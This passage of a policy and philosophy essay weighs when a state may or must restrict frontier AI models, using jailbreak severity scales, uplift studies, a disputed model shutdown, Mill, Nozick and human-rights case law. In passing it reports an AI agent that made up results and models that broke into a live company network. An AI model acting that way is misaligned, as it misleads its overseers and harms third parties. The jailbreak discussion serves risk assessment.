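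No search can prove that a model is free of jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, proved mathematically that no finite set of safeguards can stop every harmful prompt. The proof does not show how hard such prompts are to find, which varies greatly between models. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with its method cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

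### How much the model adds

Getting past the safeguards helps an attacker only if the model offers more than the attacker's other tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested this in biology by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. The novices attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus from its genetic material.

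The main outcome was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group achieved (about four people and five people). In a post-hoc analysis, chosen after seeing the data, the researchers also pooled the results of the separate tasks. They estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

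Both opponents and supporters of restrictions can cite these results accurately. Opponents can point out that novices with AI did no better on the main outcome than novices without it. The best estimate for a typical task, however, was a 40% improvement, and supporters can add that the interval around it extends to more than a doubling. That interval also includes the possibility that AI help makes people about a quarter less successful.

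The trial was too small to settle the matter. If AI help had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. An 80% chance would have required more than 300 people in each group. Larger trials could reduce this uncertainty, but they are slow. The models in this trial were more than half a year old when the results came out, so the results give little reassurance about newer models.

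### Rating a jailbreak

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale so that companies and governments could discuss a bypass in consistent terms. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
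- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two examples from Anthropic: a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

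Suppose a researcher gets a model to write a working exploit for an unknown flaw in a widely used email server, a task that would take leading experts weeks.

| Criterion | The invented case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The exploit matches the work of experts and could cause severe damage | 4, the maximum |
| Breadth | The technique works on this one flaw only | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | Low |
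| Discoverability | The researcher needed months of specialist work and reported the technique in confidence | 0 |

The total is far below the maximum, so the calculated level would fall well short of critical. But the assessors could raise it, because the model has exposed a new and serious flaw in software that many organisations run. If every security scanner detected the flaw two years later, the researcher's technique would still produce the same exploit, but the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would rate CJS-0. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a real flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it then would have been severe but would add nothing today.

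The scale would not have settled the June dispute. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, the bypass provided no capability gain and would have rated CJS-0. But officials were worried about what other people might produce with the technique. Assessors can score breadth with confidence only after someone has tried the technique on other tasks, so a low rating may only reflect limited testing.

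Resilient Cyber also criticizes the scale for not accounting for where the model is running, since a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with access to live infrastructure. It adds that the companies whose models are rated also control the scale, which invites doubts about its credibility.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, later released version 1.0 of a very similar framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework rates four factors from zero to three, with capability gain as the most important. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then.

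### Which tools to compare the model with

Both scales measure uplift against the best tools already available. This makes sense when officials are deciding whether to stop one model, because the model adds little danger if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If the baseline were no model at all, the measured uplift would include help that people already had.

But the best available tool keeps improving. Months after holding back Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 runs, and Mythos in 56. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, though CAISI had reportedly reached a similar view. If these results are right, Mythos offers hardly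 any uplift over GLM-5.3 on this task, though both may offer a great deal over having no model. If several developers each release a model slightly better than the last, the releases together could greatly increase the danger without any single one appearing to matter.

A rival model with strong safeguards is of little use to an attacker who can't get past them, so the fair comparison is with the best model that an attacker could get to do the job. That is often an open-weight model. After Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safeguards, the model refused only 6% of harmful requests, though running a model of that size takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic's comparison in June met this standard, since by its account the other public models found the same flaws without any bypass.

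The right baseline for judging a model depends on the decision. Officials considering an order against one model should compare it with the best alternative that attackers can use. If they are considering a rule that covers every developer, they should compare the model with having no model, or with the tools available at some fixed earlier date, because such a rule could change what everyone has access to.

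### From tests to real attacks

A model that takes over a simulated network may fail against a real one. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that after recent containment failures, testers should not try to make them do so. Real networks may also have staff watching for intruders. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In the espionage campaign, the agent overstated its findings and sometimes made up results, so the attackers had to check its work.

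On the other hand, the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face broke into a real company's live systems and found a previously unknown vulnerability while doing so. Success in tests therefore carries over to real systems at least sometimes. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment. They may be right about who is responsible, but the models were still capable of the attack.

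Records of actual misuse offer more direct evidence. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the users used AI to help prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. Anthropic rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second.

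That rise suggests that AI is making attackers more dangerous, but the sample covers only people whom Anthropic caught and could study in detail. Better detection of serious attackers could produce the same trend. Such records also become available only after the model is in use, too late to inform the decision about its release. Before release, evaluators can make their simulated networks more realistic by adding alarms and human defenders.

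### How quickly defenders adapt

The danger from a hacking model also depends on how many flaws remain for it to exploit. Between April and July 2026, Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software, and more than 33,000 of the flaws found so far were high or critical severity. These figures don't show how many flaws have been fixed. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Glasswing's early results are consistent with this, since they showed a backlog of open-source repairs.

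Testing a model can't show how quickly people will fix flaws, because that depends on the staff, budgets and priorities of thousands of organisations. Governments could reduce this uncertainty by collecting data on repair times, but the risk would still change. New flaws keep appearing as old ones disappear, and a capability that is advanced today may be an ordinary defensive tool later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives this as a reason why thresholds for extreme cyber risk are hard to set.

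Premise 2 is easy to satisfy, because how quickly defences will improve and how well test results will carry over to real attacks will be partly unknown for almost every new frontier model, including those that turn out to do little harm. A government that relies on premise 2 should say which unknown means severe harm can't be ruled out, and whether more testing could resolve it. In June, more testing probably could have resolved some of the uncertainty. Testers with access to Fable 5 could have tried Amazon's technique on harder targets and compared the results with what other models produced, which would have given both sides better evidence of what the technique could do.

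## Whether the state has a right to intervene

Even if officials have found a credible danger and can name the unknown that keeps them from setting an upper limit on the risk, they still need authority over the developer. Premise 3 is that the state may restrict activities that impose such risks on others. This is a claim about political morality, separate from whether a particular statute allows the restriction. John Stuart Mill and Robert Nozick both wanted governments to do little, so if they would allow a restriction, people with more trust in government probably would too.

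### Mill on the sale of poisons

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. Selling goods to the public affects other people, so Mill thought it fell within society's authority. He wrote that "damage, or probability of damage" could justify interference, though not always, so the harm did not have to be certain.

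In chapter 5 of *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill considered whether the state may ban the sale of poisons. He wrote that a ban would be right if people bought poisons only to commit murder. But people also need them for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban would stop those purchases too. He thought such a ban infringes the liberty of the buyer, not that of the maker or seller.

Mill therefore wanted precautions that would hinder a poisoner and hardly trouble anyone else. The law could make the seller label the bottle and record the time of sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, it could also require a witness. Most people could still get the poison, but a murderer would find it much harder to escape detection. Mill rejected a rule demanding a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because it would always be expensive for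 lawful buyers and sometimes impossible to meet. For alcohol, he would also let the state allow only people of known good conduct to sell it, and withdraw the licence of a seller who repeatedly allowed disorder.

Much of this applies to a model that finds software vulnerabilities. A developer can publish what the model is known to do, check who wants to use its strongest hacking functions, and record their purpose. Anthropic's 30-day retention of traffic resembles a register, and its tiers of access for security professionals resemble sales to known buyers. A shutdown corresponds to the ban. By Mill's reasoning, the June shutdown wronged Fable 5's lawful users much more than it wronged Anthropic. Those users included American companies that the order did not target. The National Law Review suggested that businesses search their software for tools that called the two models and consider disabling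 or rerouting those tools.

The analogy fails in several ways. A poisoner can reach a limited number of people, while one user of a model can attack thousands of organisations. Ball (2025) warned in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that people can replicate software without limit and use it to overwhelm society's defences, and expected any expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. Copying also defeats the register, because someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can pass it on without leaving any record, whereas a poisoner who wants more arsenic has to go back to a shop.

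Mill could also ask for a label because chemists knew what arsenic does. Nobody can write an accurate label for a capability whose reach is uncertain. Mill discussed uncertain danger in his example of a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the danger is certain and there's no time for a warning, a bystander may pull the person back. If the danger is only possible, the bystander should warn the person and let them choose. But that person is risking their own life, whereas a developer who releases a model is mostly risking other people's safety.

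Some of the differences between selling poison and deploying a model favour the developer. A pharmacist cannot monitor how a customer uses poison, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can check each request and close the customer's account. Mild precautions can therefore achieve more than they could with poison. A ban would also do more harm, because defenders can use a model to find the vulnerabilities they need to repair, whereas people seldom need poison to protect themselves from poisoners.

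### Nozick on risk and compensation

Mill based his principle on usefulness to people in the long run. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), started from individual rights and defended only a minimal state. He asked when people may use force to stop an act that might harm others. One of his examples is a man about to punish someone who may be innocent. Nozick thought that, at some probability of innocence short of certainty, the suspect's protectors could stop the punishment until they had checked the facts.

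The state could instead let people take risks and make them pay for any damage. Nozick gave several reasons why this isn't always enough. Some injuries, such as death, can't be compensated, and the person responsible may not have the money. Some acts also frighten people even when they know they would be fully compensated. Most people would be nervous if a stranger might break their arm in the next month, even if they would be paid well for it, but not if the stranger might borrow their car on the same terms. An attack on a hospital's systems is more like the broken arm, because people would fear it even if they expected full compensation.

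It is harder to say how much risk is too much. Nozick considered a rule under which an act violates someone's rights if

*p* × *H* ≥ *T*

where *p* is the probability of harming that person, *H* is the size of the harm and *T* is a fixed threshold. He found no principled way to set *T*, because the natural-rights tradition treats even the theft of a penny as a violation. Uncertain reach makes *p* a problem too. Suppose an attack would cost a small company £1 million, and the chance that a model's release leads to one is somewhere between one in a million and one in a hundred. The company's expected loss is then between £1 and £10,000. If the threshold is £100, nobody can say whether the release crosses it.

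Nozick also saw that many small risks can add up to one that people reasonably fear, although banning all of them would be excessive. The risks from a series of slightly stronger models from different developers could add up in this way. Someone then has to decide which risks are worth allowing, and Nozick noted that people without a government have no central body entitled to decide. This supports premise 3.

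Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called Nozick's treatment of risky acts radically mistaken, which is a reason to treat Nozick's rules as a guide rather than a proof. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argued that Nozick's justification of the state fails at every step. Premise 3 can hold even if Warren is right, because it assumes a legitimate government.

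### Who could claim compensation after a shutdown

Nozick held that if people forbid someone an ordinary and important activity because it might harm them, they must compensate that person for the disadvantage. His example is a driver with epilepsy who might have driven for a lifetime without an accident and now has to pay for taxis. No compensation is owed to someone who is forbidden to play Russian roulette on a stranger, or to a manufacturer who loses a dangerous but efficient process and has other profitable ones.

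Nozick argued that a state's right to forbid something may depend on compensating the people who lose by the ban. He was replying to the objection that a state owes nothing if it has the right to forbid something, and should not forbid it otherwise. Requiring compensation also gives a rough test of whether a ban is worthwhile, because people who gain little security from it would not be willing to cover the losses it causes.

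After a shutdown like the one in June, Anthropic would have a weak claim. It resembles the manufacturer, since it kept its other models on sale, and its latest valuation had topped $900 billion, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The claim would be stronger if officials had let rivals keep selling equally dangerous models. Most paying users would also have a weak claim, since they had used Fable 5 for three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. Some might be due a refund, but that would depend on their contracts.

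People who use the AI to defend computer systems have the strongest claim. Securing one's own computers is an ordinary activity, like driving, and a hospital that loses its best tool for this may stay exposed to attackers who use a different one. A supporter of the ban could answer that it also protects the hospital by taking the tool away from some attackers. If the ban makes the hospital safer overall, the hospital has no claim.

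The size of the defenders' claim and the reason for the ban both depend on uplift, or how much the model adds to what other tools can do. If weaker models find the same flaws, defenders lose little and the ban achieves little. If no other tool finds them, the ban keeps a serious weapon from criminals but also deprives hospitals of an important defence. Supervised access to the model would be a better remedy for hospitals than money, because they could still use it to find their flaws. Officials in effect provided this remedy on 26 June, when they let listed organisations return to Mythos 5, but defenders who were not on the list still had to wait.

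### Costs that fall on strangers

Much of the loss from a disaster would be an external cost, meaning a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. A developer may therefore take too few precautions even if it has weighed the risks and wants to avoid a disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competing firms do not bear the full social cost of risks they have not checked. When nobody makes them pay for failures, their spending on checks falls towards the minimum.

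Suppose a developer expects to earn £1 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing £200 billion of damage. The expected damage is £2 billion. If lawsuits and lost business would make the developer bear a tenth of any loss, its own expected loss is £200 million, so the release looks profitable. The other £1.8 billion of expected loss falls on people who had no say in the decision.

But the release may also benefit people other than the developer. If repaired software and cheaper work are worth £3 billion to them, the release is worthwhile for society after all. A developer that ignored those benefits could be too cautious. So external costs show that the developer's own judgement can't settle how much risk is acceptable, without proving that the developer is taking too much.

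Some developers appear to decide alone how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company zero on whether it consults the public or regulators about this. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry should not set such limits by itself, partly because damage that a rich country could withstand might be catastrophic in a poorer one. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-making bodies. The study compares this with aviation and medicine, where the public is most exposed but manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing harm.

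How much risk is acceptable is a moral question that a survey can't settle, and governments have no ready answer to it either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the definition of acceptable risk for frontier AI among the field's unsolved problems. A government, unlike a company, can claim to represent the people who would bear the loss, but it may still judge the risk badly.

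Courts could make developers pay for more of the damage, so that they took it into account. This would help with moderate losses, but less so where the damage exceeded the developer's assets or nobody could trace an attack to a model. Ball would instead protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they met standards set by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. He opposes a central regulator, yet he writes that free societies have a "legitimate interest" in limiting catastrophic misuse of capabilities that have only just appeared. He therefore accepts much of premise 3 and disagrees mainly about who should apply it.

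### Harm done through other people

One could argue that the state should punish the criminal and leave the developer alone, because the damage from misuse depends on the criminal's free choice. Nozick gives this objection some support. He considered a principle that would protect acts that are harmless unless someone later decides to do wrong, and noted that it might protect a person who published the plans of banks' alarm systems.

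But he did not think that one person's guilt cancels another's. If two people murder a third, each may deserve the full punishment, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity divided between them. So even if the hacker is to blame, the developer may also be responsible.

Punishment also has to deter. In Nozick's simple model, a crime pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

where *p* is now the chance that the police catch the offender, *G* is the gain from the crime and *L* is everything the offender loses if caught. If *p* is 1% and the gain is £100,000, the loss would have to exceed £9.9 million before the crime stopped paying. Many hackers work from abroad and some work for governments, so their chance of arrest may be lower still. A conviction doesn't undo the theft of medical records either.

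American tort law does not always excuse the first person in such a chain. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the rule that someone else's act does not end a person's liability if the act falls within the risk the person created. For example, a hotel that leaves its master keys on an unattended desk could not easily avoid liability by blaming the burglar. The paper accepts that a user's malicious prompt can sometimes displace the developer as the legal cause, though the developer's negligence may still count.

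Many people seem to share this view of responsibility. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held developers causally responsible when a human user was involved. They judged a developer about the same whether it had ignored its safety evaluations for profit or had never run any. Such intuitions can be wrong, but this one is sensible, because otherwise a developer could avoid responsibility for a capability whose extent is uncertain by not testing it.

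How much blame a developer deserves depends on what it could foresee and control. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses the philosopher Floridi's theory that everyone who helps cause an outcome is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. The paper finds less reason to blame toolmakers who could not foresee or prevent the harm, for instance because a user later swapped in a different model. Anthropic foresaw that people might misuse Mythos-class models, and it could cut off those who did. The publisher of an open-weight model may foresee just as much but gives up control at release, so its responsibility rests almost entirely on the decision to publish.

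The state can restrict something without blaming anyone, because prevention, unlike punishment, does not require fault. It requires only a sufficient danger and a suitable remedy. For example, a food regulator may recall a contaminated batch from a grocer who did everything right.

### Knowledge, tools and inquiry

Chemistry textbooks, search engines and ordinary programming tools all help criminals, and liberal governments generally don't restrict them. Mill thought the power to prevent crime was more open to abuse than the power to punish it, because officials could fairly describe almost any legitimate freedom as making some crime easier. Premise 3 is defensible only if it is limited to activities that substantially increase someone's power to do severe harm. The objection succeeds if a model only repeats what a criminal could find in a library.

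Using a model is also a form of inquiry. A student who asks a model how a famous computer worm spread is doing much the same thing as one who looks it up in a book. Mill thought that the freedom to publish opinions was practically inseparable from the freedom to think, and that silencing an opinion robs later generations as well as the living. The value of free inquiry is a moral reason to keep restrictions narrow, apart from any protection constitutional law gives.

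The free-expression argument against intervention has less force when a model acts, such as by breaking into a company's network, than when it expresses an opinion. Exploit code is a harder case because it shows readers how a flaw works but can also be used to attack any machine that has the flaw. Rules aimed at break-ins and finished exploits would leave most inquiry unrestricted. The June shutdown was much broader because it also cut off Fable 5's help with law, history and all its other uses.

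### A state that wants the capability for itself

The government that stopped Fable 5 had its own interest in Anthropic's models. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to let it power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Contract talks broke down, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it usually reserves for contractors tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, calling the campaign against it unlawful retaliation. In April, a federal appeals court refused to pause the designation, although another judge had blocked a wider ban on government use of Claude.

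A government in this position could use a safety power to pressure the company or to keep a hacking tool for its own agencies. This does not show that the Commerce Department had such a motive in June, but the earlier dispute gave people a reason to doubt the government's neutrality. Officials did little to remove that doubt, since they gave Anthropic no written explanation of the danger.

The developer, its rivals and its customers aren't neutral either, so leaving the decision to Anthropic would only replace one interested judge with another. A better remedy is to have people with less at stake review the evidence, and to give the company reasons it can answer. Premise 3 gives the state authority to protect third parties, so it wouldn't support an order meant to win a contract dispute.

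### Three cases

A lock-picking manual helps some burglars, but they still have to practise and can enter only one building at a time. Locksmiths and hobbyists have good uses for the manual, and other books teach the same skills. The state may punish burglary but should not ban the manual. Even a register of its readers would intrude on their privacy for very little extra safety.

A DNA synthesizer builds strands of DNA from a sequence its user chooses. Laboratories need these machines for research and medicine, but a person with enough skill might use one to help make a dangerous virus. Mill's precautions suit this case well. The state may require sellers to identify their customers and record the purpose of each purchase. It may also go further than Mill did with poisons and require buyers to hold a licence, because an epidemic could kill far more people than a poisoner could. A complete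 ban would wrong lawful buyers, but these requirements would burden them only modestly because most are laboratories that can show who they are.

A model with unknown capabilities resembles the manual when it explains how an attack works and the synthesizer when it produces one. Until someone tests it, officials can't know how dangerous its outputs are. The state's strongest right is therefore to demand access for testing, and it also has a good claim to require records of use and identity checks for the most powerful functions. Before stopping deployment for everyone, officials should also have reason to think that these narrower measures would fail. They should set a time limit on any such ban, because lawful users lose access while officials investigate.

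In June, officials could have asked Anthropic to limit Fable 5's coding functions to identified customers while testers examined the bypass. Millions of people could then have kept using the model for other work. This might not have been enough. If the bypass was as close to routine code review as Anthropic said, the company might have had trouble separating the requests it needed to restrict from other requests.

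## Whether the state has a duty to intervene

A government with the right to restrict a dangerous model is also free to leave it alone. Under Premise 4, however, the state owes people protection, so officials have to justify doing nothing as well. Suppose they had ignored Amazon's warning in June, and a criminal had then used the bypass to shut down a hospital. If the government had only a right to intervene, it would have made a choice that turned out badly, but if it had a duty, it may also have wronged the patients, who could demand an explanation and perhaps compensation.

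Whether officials deserve blame depends on what they knew and could have done. A government that ignores a credible warning fails in its duty whether or not an attack follows, but an attack that succeeds is not a failure of duty if the government took every reasonable step to prevent it.

### What people give up for protection

Thomas Hobbes and John Locke both saw protection as a large part of the reason to have a government. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people submit to a sovereign for protection and must obey only as long as the sovereign can provide it. In Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), people give the community their natural power to punish wrongdoers so that it can protect their lives, liberty and possessions.

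American and British law generally forbid a hospital to break into an attacker's computers, even to recover its own files. The hospital also can't make a developer open a new model for inspection, which only the state could do. Since the state has this power and has ruled out one kind of self-defence, it has a strong reason to act on the hospital's behalf.

The argument doesn't establish how much protection people can claim or how the state must provide it. Locke thought it would be foolish to escape dangerous neighbours by submitting to a ruler with arbitrary power, so the duty to protect can't justify every order that might reduce a danger.

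### The European duty to protect life

The closest legal equivalent to premise 4 is Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The Convention binds 46 countries, including the UK. The European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must not only refrain from killing people but also take steps to protect them from others. Lawyers call this duty to protect a positive obligation.

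*Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil, wounded the boy and killed his father. The court held that a state breaches Article 2 if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, that someone's crimes posed a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The family lost on this point because the court was not convinced that the police should have recognised such a risk.

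A risk can legally count as real even when the harm is unlikely. In *Rabone v. Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), a hospital had let a suicidal patient go home for two days. An expert put her risk of suicide at about 5% on the first day, rising to 20% by the third, and the UK Supreme Court held that this was high enough to be a real risk. When an AI capability's potential for misuse is uncertain, officials may be unable to tell whether the risk is 5% or 0.005%.

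The requirement that the potential victim be identified is usually a bigger obstacle, though the court has relaxed it. Before the 2004 school siege at Beslan, in which more than 330 people died, the Russian authorities had learned that militants planned to attack a school in the area at about the start of term. They did not know which school, but in *Tagayeva v. Russia* (2017) the court found that they knew enough to be required to act. Intelligence that a group planned to use a model against hospitals in one region might trigger the same duty, but a general worry that somebody might misuse the model would not.

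*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) is a closer match for a frontier model, because it concerned a dangerous activity rather than a known attacker. In 1991 experts warned that methane could explode in an Istanbul rubbish tip with homes built beside it, but the authorities did not vent the gas. Two years later an explosion buried ten homes in refuse and killed 39 people. The court held that when any activity, public or private, may endanger life, the state must have rules suited to that activity's particular dangers. The rules must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision, and require those responsible to take practical precautions. The court suggested that installing gas-extraction equipment in time could have worked, and did not say that Istanbul had to close the tip.

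The Turkish authorities had a clear warning about a well-understood gas. *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), about the illegal dumping and burning of toxic waste near Naples, involved more uncertainty, since nobody could establish exactly how the pollution had affected each applicant's health. The court held that Italy still had to protect them, because an important part of the duty was to find out how serious the risk was. Otherwise a government could escape its obligations by not investigating. But Italy had known about the general danger for years, so the judgment doesn't mean that a bare suspicion is enough to create the duty.

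Article 2 could cover an attack on a hospital or an engineered epidemic, but not most data theft. Article 8, which protects private life, fills part of this gap. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone posted a dating advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the internet provider identify the culprit. The court found that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life because it lacked a law giving the police that power. A government can therefore breach its duty by failing to give officials a power they need.

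### DeShaney and the duties Congress could create

US constitutional law imposes no general duty on the state to intervene. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had recorded repeated signs that a father was beating his young son but left the boy with him. The father then beat the boy so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the county had not violated the Constitution. The majority reasoned that the due process clause limits what the state may do to people but does not require it to protect them from one another.

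The majority recognised a duty towards people whom the state holds in custody. It also noted that the county had not created the danger to Joshua or made him more vulnerable to it. Some lower courts have since allowed claims where officials did create a danger. The victim of an attack with a privately built model would normally fit neither exception, but might have a stronger claim if officials had persuaded the developer to remove safeguards and a criminal had then obtained the version without them.

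Under DeShaney, legislatures can still create duties that the Constitution does not impose. Congress could require an agency to test every frontier model and let victims sue if the agency failed to do so. The ruling also does not settle whether the state has a moral duty to intervene. Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that Wisconsin had directed all reports of child abuse to one department, so other people would assume that the department was dealing with them. If hospitals come to rely on official testing of AI models, the government will similarly have a stronger moral duty to test the models properly.

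### Harm across borders

Countries also have duties to one another. After mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors, the International Court of Justice held in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) that a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to violate other states' rights. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on preventing serious cross-border harm from hazardous activities. The articles define risk to include a low probability of disaster. They would require states to assess such activities, authorise them in advance and take reasonable care to prevent harm, but not to guarantee that none will occur.

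In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state's duty of care applies even when the scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as there are plausible indications of potential risk. An AI capability whose potential for misuse is uncertain could easily meet that standard.

The standard probably does not apply to hacking. The 2001 draft covers only harm caused through physical consequences, such as smoke or floodwater crossing a border. In 2021, the US and the UK both said that states had not yet established a binding duty of care for cyberspace. A country attacked with the help of an American model would therefore struggle to show that the United States had broken the law by allowing the model's release.

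### Investigate, prepare, prohibit

A state's duty to protect people can include at least three separate duties. A duty to investigate means following up warnings, getting access to the model and testing it. A duty to prepare means reducing the damage an attack could do, for example by repairing hospital software, keeping backups and passing the laws that officials would need in an emergency. A duty to prohibit means stopping the deployment.

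Uncertainty can give the state a duty to investigate, because investigating is the way to reduce uncertainty. The state also needs much weaker evidence to justify an investigation than to justify a ban. Suppose a disaster would cost £20 billion, and a ban would certainly prevent it but cost users £500 million. The ban is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster exceeds 2.5%. Officials believe the chance is either 10% or 0.01%, depending on a property of the model they haven't tested.

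If the chance is 10%, the ban produces a net gain of £1.5 billion. If it is 0.01%, the ban wastes almost the whole £500 million. Without a test, officials should ban the model only if they think the probability that the chance is 10% is at least about one in four. But a £10 million test that would reveal the answer is worth running even if that probability is only one in 150, since a 1/150 chance of gaining £1.5 billion is worth £10 million. Officials can more easily judge that the probability is above one in 150 than that it is above one in four, though they may be unable to estimate it precisely.

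The calculation assumes that the test can finish before serious harm occurs. This is reasonable if the developer can withdraw the model, but not if the developer is about to publish its weights. In that case, the duty to investigate may include a duty to delay publication for a few weeks. The delay needs a deadline, or officials could turn it into a ban by never finishing the test.

Uncertainty about misuse can also give the state a duty to prepare. A hospital benefits from repairing its software even if the model that prompted the repair turns out to be harmless, because another model or a human attacker might have found the same flaw. But money limits this duty, since a health ministry also has to prepare for floods and epidemics and can't spend its whole budget on a vague worry about AI. The duty is strongest for cheap measures that would help against many kinds of attack.

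The state may have a duty to stop a deployment without conclusive proof that the model is dangerous. Before concluding that it does, officials should have a credible account of how the model could cause severe harm, and reason to think that testing has confirmed a serious danger or can't settle the matter in time. They should also expect narrower measures to fail and a ban to leave people safer overall. If they know only that they can't rule out a disaster, their duty is to find out more and prepare, not to prohibit the deployment.

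Amazon's report gave the US government good reason on 11 June to investigate Fable 5. Whether the government also had a duty to shut the model down depended on how far the bypass could reach, which the public evidence does not show.

### Protection in both directions

A ban can also leave people unprotected. A model that writes exploits can help a hospital find a flaw before criminals do, and one that helps with dangerous biology may also help to develop a vaccine. If the state must protect patients from hackers, it seems equally bound to protect them from undiscovered flaws and untreated diseases. If a ban would prevent 10 deaths from attacks but cause 15 by slowing repairs and research, a duty to save lives would count against it. The DeShaney majority noted a similar problem when it wrote that the social workers would probably have faced complaints about intruding on Joshua's family if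 they had removed him too soon.

One reply is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Philippa Foot defended a distinction of this kind in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In one of her examples, a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who can't be moved. Foot thought the hospital must not make the gas. By the same reasoning, a model's benefits would not automatically outweigh deaths that its release caused.

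This reply works better for a developer than for a government. A developer that releases a model contributes to whatever criminals do with it, though less directly than Foot's hospital contributes to harm, because the criminals make their own choices. If it holds the model back, it only withholds a benefit. For a government, the comparison may be reversed. It allows harm that other people cause if it permits the release, but forbidding the release means using force to keep a hospital from getting a tool that the developer was willing to supply, which is closer to doing harm.

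Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule offered a way around this difficulty in a 2005 article on capital punishment. They argued that the distinction between acts and omissions makes little sense for governments, which always have to choose between policies, including not intervening. If they are right, officials should compare the deaths expected under each policy and can't excuse either set as a mere omission. The objection still applies to any duty to prohibit a model without considering what it could do for defenders and patients.

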